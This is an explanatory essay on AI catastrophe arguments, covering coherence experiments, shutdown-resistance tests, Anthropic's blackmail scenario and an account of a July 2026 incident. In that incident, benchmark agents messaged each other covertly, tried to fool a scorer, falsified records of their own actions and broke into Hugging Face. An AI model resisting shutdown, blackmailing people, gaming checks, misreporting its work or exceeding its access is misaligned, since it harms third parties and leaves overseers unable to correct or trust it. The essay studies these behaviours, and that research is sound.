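### A rival view with similar expectations

Twelve days after *AI 2027* appeared, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) published *AI as Normal Technology*, which describes a different future. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world without becoming a separate species with its own plans. In slides about the essay, Narayanan distinguishes the invention of a method from the development of products that use it, and both from the slow process by which people adopt and adapt to those products. A good model is still far from a useful product, so fast progress in methods need not change the economy quickly.

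Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is not easy to test either. They describe its aim as "stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition", and because they reject a sudden takeoff, they saw no need to look further ahead. They did make some definite predictions about AI's abilities in forecasting and persuasion, which a critic in *AI is not normal technology* expects to fail. Another reply, AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, disputes six of their theses. Most concern how fast AI will advance and spread, or which risks deserve attention now. One concerns whether people can keep AI under control without aligning it (links 4 and 6).

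In July 2025 Kapoor, Larsen and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini spent two days at a workshop looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future. To their surprise, they couldn't find any. That November, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) listed eleven points on which the two teams agreed. Carlini wrote the first draft, and the others revised it until it represented their views.

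Both teams thought AI might match or beat experts on nearly all existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but neither would be very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. Both expected AI to matter at least as much as the internet. They also expected the world of early 2029 to look basically like that of 2025, with people still doing most jobs. The *AI 2027* team agreed "only barely" that strong AGI, meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can do, would probably not arrive before 2029. By the time they said this, their median forecasts for AGI had moved to 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland. These were still much earlier than the expert panel's 2050, which used the panel's own definition of AGI.

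Both teams also agreed that nobody has solved alignment for current systems, that AIs will remain misaligned on the current trajectory, and that evaluations will often miss the misalignment. Another chatbot that deceives its users would therefore surprise neither team. They disagree about much stronger systems. Narayanan and Kapoor think other ways of controlling AI will help manage its effects, whereas Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect those controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

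Kokotajlo argued that two theories with the same predictions are equally hard to falsify, and AI 2027 and the normal-technology view make nearly the same predictions for most of this decade. Each team has nevertheless said something about what would change its mind. Kapoor and colleagues write that if strong AGI is developed and deployed within ten years, the normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful. Narayanan and Kapoor also think they are more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself recursively. A commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* reports that Narayanan would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026.

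In the comments on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a discussion of what might change the *AI 2027* team's forecasts mentions METR's time horizons, uplift studies, and revenue from AI coding. Any of these could show that the dates are wrong, but not that the goals of future AI will be harmless. Lifland and Kokotajlo doubted that anyone would know by the end of 2026 whether the takeoff would begin in 2027.

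The arrival of strong AGI before 2029 would heavily favour the *AI 2027* team over the other team, but its absence would count only slightly against them, because both teams think it will probably come later. This evidence would also come very late for anyone who wanted to learn about motives from weaker systems.

The teams said they were working on measures that would tell their two futures apart sooner. A reader of the joint statement proposed a case in which AI does 60–70% of the work of AI research by 2027 but people still supply the creative ideas. Even such an extraordinary change might not show which team was right. Both had already agreed that automating part of AI research would speed it up without a dramatic jump, because the remaining parts would hold it back.

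## Experiments on whether more capable models are more coherent

The *AI 2027* team and its critics were still looking for measures that would show early which of their two predicted futures was happening. Link 3 of the catastrophe theory suggests one. If capable systems pursue goals coherently, models' choices should fit a single set of goals better as the models become more capable. Researchers can test this on existing models. Of the two teams that have tried, one reported in 2025 that larger models had more consistent preferences, and the other reported in 2026 that the longer models worked, the less consistent their errors became.

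### The money pump and the theorem

The main reason to expect coherence is that incoherence leads to avoidable losses. The man in the earlier example pays a penny for each of three swaps and ends up with his original apple. Because he prefers the pear to the apple, the plum to the pear and the apple to the plum, a trader can sell him the same three swaps repeatedly. After a thousand rounds he has lost $30 and still has one apple. Philosophers call this a money pump.

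The pennies could stand for anything useful, such as time or computing power, so an agent with almost any goal does better without the cycle. Yudkowsky argues that strong enough optimisation will remove all such waste that is easy to detect. People could not then predict any particular incoherence in the agent's behaviour.

Cycles are only one way to be incoherent. A theorem that John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s deals with the rest. It concerns choices between lotteries, meaning sets of outcomes with a probability for each, and it has four conditions:

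- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.

The theorem proves that if an agent's preferences meet all four conditions, there is a utility function *u* such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when it has the higher expected utility,

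*p*₁*u*(*x*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*x*₂) + …

where each *p* is the probability of an outcome *x*. Apart from the choice of a zero and a unit, only one function will do. If we set *u*(A) at 1 and *u*(C) at 0, and the agent is indifferent between B and a 70% chance of A with a 30% chance of C, then *u*(B) must be 0.7.

This result is about which preferences a utility function can describe. It does not imply that the agent calculates utilities, that any real agent meets the conditions, or that the outcomes it cares about are dangerous.

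### Does coherence imply goals?

Rohin Shah objected that a coherent agent need not pursue a goal in any ordinary sense. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that rates that history above all others. For example, a robot arm that twitches at random for an hour perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to that exact sequence of twitches and 0 to everything else.

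*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts this as technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. One possible reply is that the trick works only because we saw a single history. If we also knew what the arm would have done in other circumstances, far fewer utility functions would fit. Shah agreed that the claim is then no longer empty, but maintained that coherence arguments still don't imply a risk from AI without further assumptions about the world or about which utility functions are likely.

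Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defended the weaker claim that coherence arguments give a reason to expect pressure towards goal-directed behaviour, even if they don't guarantee it. She used "goal-directed" to mean consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. A commenter answered that the case needed an account of goal-directedness that doesn't apply to every agent, rather than a better argument for coherence.

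Shah is right about the logic. Anyone who tests a model for coherence therefore has to specify the list of outcomes before the test, because otherwise every model passes.

Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* disputes an earlier step in the argument. People who write about AI safety often cite theorems that supposedly show that an agent is liable to choose a strategy worse than another available one unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. Thornley says no such theorems exist. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result starts from the four conditions and does not involve exploitation. Thornley thinks the question is whether advanced AI will meet those conditions, and that each one needs its own argument.

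The money pump is an argument for transitivity, but completeness is harder to defend. Suppose Ann has no preference between a job as a doctor and a job as a violinist, and still has none when the doctor's job pays an extra $1,000 a year. No utility function fits her preferences, because the violinist's job would need the same utility as both versions of the doctor's job, and she prefers the better-paid one. A trader might try to move her from the better-paid doctor's job to the violinist's job and then to the worse-paid doctor's job. She can prevent this, even without a utility function, by never accepting anything worse than an option she has already given up.

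Several readers disputed Thornley's terminology. They thought that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem plainly is a coherence theorem, since it derives a utility function from sensible conditions. Another reader of *There are no coherence theorems* made the more substantial point that Thornley needed a stronger case against completeness and against other ways of building arguments like the money pump. That would matter if Ann's rule turned out to disadvantage the agent or to be hard to follow in complicated situations. As things stand, Thornley has shown that an agent can avoid obvious waste without maximising anything. His objection removes a guarantee of coherence, but training may still produce coherence, and finding out requires looking at trained models.

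### Asking models what they prefer

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between two descriptions of possible events by answering "A" or "B". The 500 descriptions ranged from receiving a kayak or becoming a fry cook at McDonald's to an asteroid devastating the Earth. The team generally asked each question ten times, in both orders. Because 500 descriptions make 124,750 pairs, the team used a program to pick the pairs likely to be most informative.

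They then fitted a model in which each outcome's utility varies randomly around a mean *μ* with a standard deviation *σ*. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

Φ( (*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a distance on a bell curve into a probability. If two outcomes have means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 1, the model should choose the better one 76% of the time. The more accurately the fitted utilities predict choices that the team held back, the more coherent the preferences are.

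Accuracy rose with scale. The chance that three preferences form a cycle, like the one in the money pump, fell below 1% in the largest models, compared with 25% for a model answering at random. Larger models also valued lotteries closer to the expected utility of their outcomes, including when they had to judge the probabilities themselves, as with an election. The utilities could also be read from the numbers inside the models, more accurately in larger models.

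Having few cycles in its preferences is only weak evidence that a model has goals. A program that always chooses whichever description comes first alphabetically has complete and transitive preferences without having any goals. The lottery results are harder to get by accident, but a model that has learned how people usually rank events, and how probability affects their choices, might produce them without having goals. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' utilities were more similar to each other, and suggested that overlapping training text was the cause.

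The team checked whether superficial changes altered the answers. GPT-4o and its smaller version gave similar rankings in seven languages, with typing errors, with different labels for the options, and in the middle of long software logs. The order of the options caused more trouble. When GPT-4o had no firm preference, it tended to pick "A" regardless of which option that was, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick "B". Mazeika and colleagues averaged the two orders, which turns such answers into a 50–50 split. They argued that the models were expressing indifference in a format that didn't allow it, and showed that averaging makes the utilities fit much better. Their explanation is plausible, but an agent whose choice depends on the order of the options is also incoherent in one ordinary sense, and averaging hides this before coherence is measured. This order effect became rarer in larger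 models, which favours the team's general conclusion.

A model also may not act on its answers to survey questions. To test this, the team asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option a little over 60% of the time. This shows a connection between the models' rankings and their choices, but the models only stated those choices and did not act on them.

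Mazeika and colleagues also offered models $1,000 now or a different sum after a delay of up to five years. Larger models' answers fitted a hyperbolic curve better, in which value falls quickly at first and slowly later. The team emphasised that such models give considerable weight to the distant future, but hyperbolic discounting is also a textbook source of inconsistency. Suppose an agent divides any sum by 1 + 0.2*t*, where *t* is the delay in months. It takes $100 now over $115 next month, which is worth only $96 to it. But it prefers $115 in thirteen months, which it values at $32, to $100 in twelve, which it values at $29. If it still uses the same curve a year later, it will want the $100 instead, so a trader could charge it for choosing the $115 and again for switching back. The models only answered questions about delays from the present, so nobody knows whether they would switch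 in this way. If they would, scale made their choices at different times less consistent with each other, even though it made their rankings more coherent.

The second result is that larger models gave lower utility to futures in which their own preferences had been reversed, as the catastrophe theory would predict. But when Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on about 10,000 answers from a simulated citizens' assembly, its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Giving low utility to a change does not show that a model can prevent it, and the team says its results do not indicate that current models actively resist such changes.

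### The hot mess hypothesis

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed instead that systems become less coherent as they get smarter, which he called the hot mess theory. He argued that acting only in pursuit of a well-defined goal is an extremely strong constraint, which should become harder to satisfy as a system becomes more complex.

His first evidence was a survey of 15 people. Four of them listed 60 machine learning models, animals, well-known humans and institutions, five others ranked the list by intelligence, and six ranked it by coherence. Entities that ranked higher for intelligence ranked lower for coherence. The survey was small, and its question about coherence combined several ideas, including how well a single fixed utility function explains an entity's behaviour and how far the entity undermines itself. A thermostat does well on the first of these because it has only one simple aim,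 while a person with many aims does badly even if they don't undermine any of them.

Sohl-Dickstein later helped to test the idea on language models. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran each model at least 30 times on the same question and divided its errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. The team divides variance by total error to get a measure it now calls error-incoherence. The measure is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

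The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included graduate-level science questions, general knowledge questions, software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, and questions about AI safety, such as how the model would feel about being disconnected. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function.

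| What changed | Effect on error-incoherence |
|---|---|
| Longer reasoning or more actions | Rose in every main setting |
| Larger model, easy questions | Fell |
| Larger model, hardest questions | Stayed level or rose, with noisy results; Llama 3 was an exception on general knowledge |
| Larger network, bowl task | Rose |
| Larger reasoning allowance | Fell slightly, except for Claude Sonnet 4 |
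| Averaging several answers | Fell sharply |

Models usually reason longer on harder questions, so the team also compared attempts at the same question. For each question, they split a model's attempts into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The two halves were about equally accurate, but errors in the longer half were much more scattered.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation. For many questions, a short argument may plausibly support only one or two of the answers, while a long argument could support any of them. Long attempts would then scatter more because of the questions, whichever model answered. The comparison doesn't rule this out. The correlation would still hold, but it would be less clear that errors scatter the same way on other kinds of long task.

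### What the measure counts as incoherent

The fiercest criticism was about the word "incoherence". In *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM complains that the paper and its publicity switch between the word's technical and ordinary meanings. He imagines a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million. Almost all of its error is variance, so it counts as extremely incoherent under the technical definition, although it hardly ever goes wrong.

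The software tasks show how far the two meanings can diverge. Each unit test is either passed or failed, so if a model passes a test with probability *p*, the team's formulas give

error = 1 − *p*, bias² = (1 − *p*)², variance = *p*(1 − *p*)

and dividing variance by error leaves *p*. For a single test, error-incoherence is simply the pass rate. A model that passes 30% of the time scores 30%, and a better model that passes 90% of the time scores 90%. With many tests, the measure is the average pass rate, weighted by how often the model fails each one.

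This doesn't explain away the finding about length. As models took more actions on the software tasks, their total errors grew and error-incoherence still rose, so the extra failures came largely on tests that the models sometimes passed. But higher error-incoherence doesn't show that a model is less competent or has a less steady purpose.

Members of the team accepted part of the criticism. One said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they had studied, and that some of the writing overstated the implications for superintelligence. They revised the blog post and adopted the term "error-incoherence". In the revised post, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent and call the effect of length their most robust finding.

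They still held the larger claim. One member replied to RobertM that his hypothetical model would be in a much better position than a model with the same amount of error, all from bias, because any unintended goal the hypothetical model pursued would vary between copies and over time. By the same reasoning, scheming would show up as bias, since a scheming model would consistently bring about an outcome its developers didn't want.

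That holds only for a schemer that acts the same way every time. Suppose a model sabotages one run in a hundred, chosen at random to avoid detection, and passes the test in the others. Its error-incoherence is 99%, even though its purpose never changes. Models had little reason to behave like this on any of the benchmarks, and the team believed that the tasks rewarded what their designers intended. Most of the bias they measured therefore probably came from lack of ability rather than from the wrong goals that link 4 describes.

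*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the observation about length but argues that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies. If so, a rise in the total would be a poor guide to what happens later, because better training might fix one kind of failure and leave the others.

### Why both results can be right

A single model could produce the results of both *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al.) and *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele et al.), though they can look contradictory. The first paper studied which outcomes a model says it prefers, where there is no right answer, while the second studied how a model misses a right answer. To score how well their utilities fit, Mazeika's team counted only the option that a model chose more often. A model that picks *x* over *y* 60% of the time therefore scores as well as one that does so 95% of the time,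 even though two runs of the first model would disagree 48% of the time.

The two papers also differ in the length of the answers they studied. *Utility Engineering* asked for a single letter, while *The Hot Mess of AI* found the least scatter where models reasoned least. A model could have a stable ranking of outcomes and still lose track of it during a long task.

The two studies come close to each other on questions about shutdown. When asked about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between the two options in almost every run. Hägele and colleagues chose this example because it was among the most variable in their data, so it doesn't show that models lack settled preferences about shutdown in general. But it does show that an average of many answers may not predict what a model will do on one occasion.

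Averaging can also be part of a system's design. Combining *n* answers from o4-mini divided the variance by about *n* and left the bias alone. If half of a model's error is variance, combining 32 answers brings its error-incoherence down to

(0.5 / 32) / (0.5 + 0.5 / 32) = 3%

Developers could build a fairly coherent system from an incoherent model by running it many times and averaging the results. Hägele and colleagues note that this is often impractical when actions can't be undone. The approach still works for planning, because a system can compare many drafts before it acts.

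### The property the theory needs

Yudkowsky and Soares count an AI as wanting something if it reliably steers towards an outcome and adapts when circumstances change. Neither study measured this. Someone can rank 500 events consistently and do nothing to bring any of them about. A strong chess program still steers towards winning even though its errors are mostly variance, since it loses in different ways on different days.

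Scattered errors wouldn't make a powerful system safe, either. A comment on *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* suggests asking how much influence a system has on its environment, because too much influence will kill people if it is directed at an outcome they can't choose. An AI could waste much of its effort and still have enough influence to do this. Because the danger depends on influence, evidence that a model is coherent doesn't show that it is dangerous.

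The larger disagreement is about what we can learn from present models. Hägele and colleagues argue that language models are not naturally optimisers, and that training one to pursue any goal reliably takes considerable effort. Critics answered that AI companies are making that effort because they want models that can work on long tasks. A member of the team replied that the companies are trying to reduce total error and hardly care how it divides into bias and variance. He also expected measured trends to predict superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do. Relying on measured trends is reasonable when they are clear. In these experiments, the trend with length is clear, but the trend with model size, which matters more for forecasts about more capable systems, changes direction with the difficulty of the question.

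Both results are therefore weak evidence about the catastrophe theory. If a believer gave a 90% chance to larger models having more consistent preferences, and a critic who thinks models just imitate people more accurately gave it 80%, the result would raise the theory's probability from 50% to 53% for someone undecided between them. Scattered errors on long tasks count only somewhat against Soares's expectation that wanting and success at long tasks go together, because he was comparing systems of different ability and the clearest result compares tasks of different length.

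The theory's advocates hadn't chosen either measure. Nobody specified a test of coherence when Ngo asked for predictions in 2021, and Soares later made a forecast about wanting without saying how to measure it. The closest thing to a test is Yudkowsky's remark, made before either study, that people should be unable to predict a strong optimiser's incoherence. Researchers could ask people to predict when a model will contradict itself, and check whether they do worse with more capable models. The decline of the habit of picking "A" would count in his favour. But he never said how capable a model must be before the rule applies, so a model whose contradictions people could still predict wouldn't refute him. Sohl-Dickstein, by contrast, published a definite prediction of the trend more than two years before the main experiments, and it was right on some tasks and wrong on the easy ones.

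Researchers could test link 3 more closely by giving an agent a long task with a definite end, starting it from several different positions, blocking its usual route, and recording where it finishes. Partway through, they would tell it to work towards a different goal. Both sides should expect more capable agents to get past more obstacles, but they disagree about whether those agents will drop the old goal when told to.

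## Self-preservation in laboratory tests and in the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

Researchers have already run a simpler version of that test by telling models partway through a task that they are about to be shut down and recording whether they let it happen. These experiments bear on link 5 of the catastrophe theory, the claim that most goals lead to self-preservation and resource-seeking. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, giving the theory's advocates and critics a case that nobody had set up as a demonstration.

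### From a chess robot to a theorem

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the argument behind link 5 in his 2008 paper "The Basic AI Drives". He imagined a robot built only to play chess. Without special precautions, he argued, it would resist being turned off, break into other machines, copy itself and gather resources regardless of anyone's safety. It would do this even without a fear of death, because it can't win games while turned off and would win more with more computing power. In 2012, Nick Bostrom argued more generally that a very wide range of final goals would give an intelligent agent reason to stay in operation, keep its present goals, improve its own thinking and acquire resources.

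For both of them, survival is a means to something else. An agent that could serve its goal better by being destroyed should accept destruction, so the argument predicts that an agent will resist shutdown only when shutdown would interfere with its goal.

In "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" (2021), Alex Turner and colleagues expressed part of this mathematically. They studied an agent that moves among a finite set of situations, each with a reward, and always follows the best possible strategy. Suppose the outcomes one move leaves open include a relabelled copy of all the outcomes another move leaves open. They proved that for most reward functions, an agent that cares enough about the distant future will favour the first move at least as much as the second. "Most" here means that if we take any set of rewards and shuffle them among the outcomes, at least half of the shuffles favour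 the move with more options.

Shutdown is the natural example. Say that switching the agent off leads to one final outcome, and that leaving it on lets it choose among *n* others. If each outcome is equally likely to have the highest reward, the agent prefers being off with probability

1 / (*n* + 1)

which is 25% with three alternatives and 1% with 99.

This result applies to a trained language model only under several assumptions. The model has to act as though it pursued a single reward function almost perfectly, which the experiments on coherence don't establish. It has to look far enough ahead for the options lost through shutdown to matter. Training also has to produce goals roughly as the shuffle does, without favouring any outcome in advance. This last assumption is the weakest, since developers train models to follow instructions, including instructions to stop. If training made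 compliance the top priority in 90% of models and gave the rest random goals, only about 10% of all models would resist shutdown, even with 99 alternatives to it.

Thornley, who denies that coherence theorems exist, has proved three theorems about shutdown in *The Shutdown Problem*. They suggest that agents meeting some seemingly innocuous conditions will often try to stop someone from pressing the shutdown button, or to get someone to press it, even to their own detriment. Developers lose control of the button in either case, though only an agent that tries to prevent shutdown is preserving itself. These theorems, too, apply to a real model only if it meets the conditions.

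### Telling a model to stop

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that looks for dangerous behaviour in AI systems, ran the best-known shutdown tests in 2025. Its post *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* presents the tests as a check on researchers' decades-old prediction that smarter AIs would learn to prevent their own shutdown in order to finish their assigned tasks.

In Palisade's tests, a model worked through a series of questions on a computer, using a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, it learned that the next use of the command would run a script that shut it down. Palisade counted the model as resisting if it still answered later questions. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al.) reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several of the models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted the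 shutdown mechanism to complete the task.

Behavior differed a lot between models and depended on how strongly and clearly the prompt told them to allow the shutdown, and on where the instruction appeared. Models obeyed it less often in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer writes, than in the user's message. This surprised the researchers, since developers generally want the system prompt to take precedence. A wish to survive would also be a poor explanation, because an agent that wanted to survive would have no obvious reason to care which part of the prompt contained the instruction.

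*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models could well count as evidence against widespread resistance to shutdown. It also separates three claims that people tend to conflate: that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations, that some future systems will too unless somebody intervenes substantially, and that some future systems will resist when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. Palisade's experiments support the first claim and make the second plausible. The third needs a further argument, because a model that skips a shutdown script to finish some easy questions might still stop if it understood that people would die.

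In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team briefly investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted shutdown in Palisade's environment by examining the reasoning the model wrote. The team concluded that the model was misguidedly trying to complete what it took to be its main goal. When the researchers stated explicitly in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority, the resistance vanished.

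A Palisade researcher replied that many people had misunderstood this result. After talking with Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, the Palisade researcher reported that they agreed the resistance came largely from something like a drive to complete tasks, not from an overall motive to survive. The Palisade researcher was still not satisfied, because showing that a behaviour exists doesn't explain it, and nobody understands well enough how training shapes a model's motives.

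Despite this agreement, link 5 is still disputed. A commenter on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* distinguished between narrow and general instrumental convergence. In the narrow kind, a model avoids shutdown because being off would prevent it from doing the particular task it has just received. In the general kind, training leaves the model with a tendency to preserve itself whenever it has the choice, even if instructions can override that tendency. The commenter thought Palisade's results fitted the narrow kind and no longer saw them as much evidence for the general kind.

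Suppose someone thinks narrow and general resistance are equally likely, and expects a clear instruction to end the resistance with probability 90% if it is narrow and 30% if it is general. DeepMind's finding then lowers the probability of general resistance from 50% to 25%. This weakens the case for treating the tests as proof of a survival drive. It weakens Omohundro's argument less, because that argument doesn't require such a drive, although his chess robot would not have stopped just because someone explained that stopping mattered more than chess.

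Another participant in the thread preferred a different explanation, that the model sees that avoiding shutdown would help with many goals but doesn't find this compelling enough to override an explicit instruction. On that view, researchers should measure how strong such reasoning is, and whether it gets stronger as companies train models on longer tasks. A good test of link 5 would be to record, for each new model, how emphatic an instruction has to be before the model reliably lets itself be shut down. Someone who believes the catastrophe theory should expect the required emphasis to rise with training on long tasks, while someone who thinks developers get what they train for should expect it to fall.

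### Blackmail in a staged company

Anthropic's study "Agentic Misalignment" used more elaborate stories. One item on Yudkowsky and Soares's list of misbehaviour comes from this study, in which models seemed willing to kill a person to avoid an update. The researchers gave models considerable autonomy, put obstacles in the way of their goals and watched for harmful responses. In the blackmail scenario, a model could try to prevent an action that someone was about to take. According to Anthropic's account, reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), models from every major provider it tested showed "at least some willingness" to engage in behaviour such as blackmail and corporate espionage. When Anthropic published the study, it knew of no such case in real use.

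"At least some willingness" is an easy standard to meet. A model that resorts to blackmail in only one run in a hundred has a 95% chance of doing so at least once in 300 runs, so how often it happens matters more than whether it ever does.

It also matters whether the model believed the scenario was real. If a model blackmails mostly in runs where it writes that the situation is a test, it may be acting out the plot it thinks the researchers have in mind. Blackmail that occurs mostly when the model writes that the situation is real is more worrying, because the model may be behaving well when it suspects that someone is watching. But what a model writes about its beliefs is a rough guide to what causes its behaviour, since details of the scenario could prompt both the statement and the blackmail.

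The sharpest criticism of this kind of research came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare the study of AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1970s to find out whether apes could master human language. They argue that the ape researchers were too quick to attribute human traits to their animals, relied too much on anecdotes and descriptions, and lacked a strong theory of what they were looking for. They recommend that scheming researchers actively avoid the same mistakes.

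The first complaint applies to Anthropic's account. Anthropic says the harmful behaviours came "not from confusion or error, but from deliberate strategic reasoning", but its evidence is text the model wrote, which might equally come from a model continuing a familiar kind of story. Palisade can answer the complaint about anecdotes because it ran a great many trials and varied the wording. The lack of theory is a more serious problem for its tests. Palisade and DeepMind worked out whether "resistance" meant a survival drive or an eagerness to finish the task only after seeing the results, so neither interpretation counts as a prediction.

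People who take comfort from present models can also make the first mistake. If they infer kindness from a chatbot's politeness, they are attributing a human trait to it on thin evidence.

### The intrusion

The events of July 2026 began with ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, an AI agent is given a known software flaw and must use it to retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on such tasks without the safeguards it applies to its public products. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

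METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the agents did instead. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave each other messages, and sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

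Most of the trouble started with tasks that nobody could solve as instructed. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw. Agents given such tasks soon found the flags by another route, but they had read about the benchmark and believed that a scorer would check their transcripts to see how they had done it. They spent days trying to find out how the scorer worked and how to fool it, and attacked Hugging Face hoping to find clues there. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check the method, so they could have submitted the flags they already had.

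METR looked at 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when most agents did, and used an AI system to label the reasons for joining that they gave in their reasoning. An agent could give more than one reason.

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials in general | 66 |
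| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For around 60 of the 100, the main reason was to understand or reach the scorer. These figures are rough. METR didn't have time to check the labels carefully, and GPT-5.6 Sol did much of its reading, though copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The investigators could not run the research model themselves, and at least 7% of the transcripts contained small tests in which agents had falsified the record of their own actions.

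Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some wrote that it was unethical, but only a few refrained. METR found between three and six that considered alerting a human, and none that did so.

The agents' attitude to their own survival was more unusual. Some of the group's experiments were likely to ruin the task of whichever agent ran them, so coordinators looked for volunteers, preferably ones with little computing budget left. One coordinator asked a volunteer to confirm that it accepted "permadeath". Another agent wrote that its gut told it not to throw away its remaining budget, then that the information would be valuable to many others, and apparently went ahead. But the agent that first proposed one of these experiments removed its version minutes before finishing, because it judged the risk to its score too high.

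### Three explanations

Of the three proposed explanations, instrumental convergence has the oldest prediction. In 2008 Omohundro predicted that a machine with a harmless goal would break into other computers and gather resources, and in 2026 agents with the goal of passing a test did so. Two-thirds of METR's sample aimed to get infrastructure or credentials in general. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began pursuing access, information and other things that might be useful to the group.

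The self-sacrifice counts against an individual survival drive, but not much against convergence in Omohundro's sense. An agent that believed its own score was already lost gave up little by ending its run. Convergence doesn't explain why it would care about the other agents' scores, though. It also fits poorly with how little the agents did to hide from people. METR found frequent reasoning about how to get past automated checks, but only rare and weak reasoning about evading humans, even though humans were the ones who could switch the agents off.

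The second explanation is that training had taught the agents to chase scores. Researchers had seen programs collect rewards in unintended ways for decades, as in the case of the simulated bicycle, and *AI 2027* predicted that training AI on long tasks would give it goals based on success at tasks. If this is right, the trouble should concentrate where honest work can't succeed. It did. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks before the incident, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore

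(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely as any other task to come up.

OpenAI also found a likely source of the behaviour. During a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and training reinforced this. OpenAI explains the cooperation similarly, as a habit that spread from exercises in which agents were supposed to work together. That would account for the sacrifices better than convergence does. But OpenAI worked out this explanation after the event, and METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

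Score-seeking can lead to other misbehavior. When other researchers deliberately trained models to cheat in this way, the models also began to sabotage safety research and cooperate with hackers, which nobody had rewarded. The first two explanations also overlap, because stealing credentials to pass a test is itself a narrow form of instrumental convergence. They predict different behavior once an agent's score is safe. An agent that only seeks a high score should stop, while Omohundro's robot should keep gathering resources for the next game. The July intrusion doesn't show which explanation is right, because the agents wrongly believed that their scores were never safe.

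The third explanation is poor containment, which predicted that sufficiently capable agents would get through weak barriers. OpenAI provides a good deal of evidence for it. One of its teams noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant those observations were. If OpenAI's current monitoring had been running, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In later tests, the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT reduced a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure, in some cases more than 100-fold.

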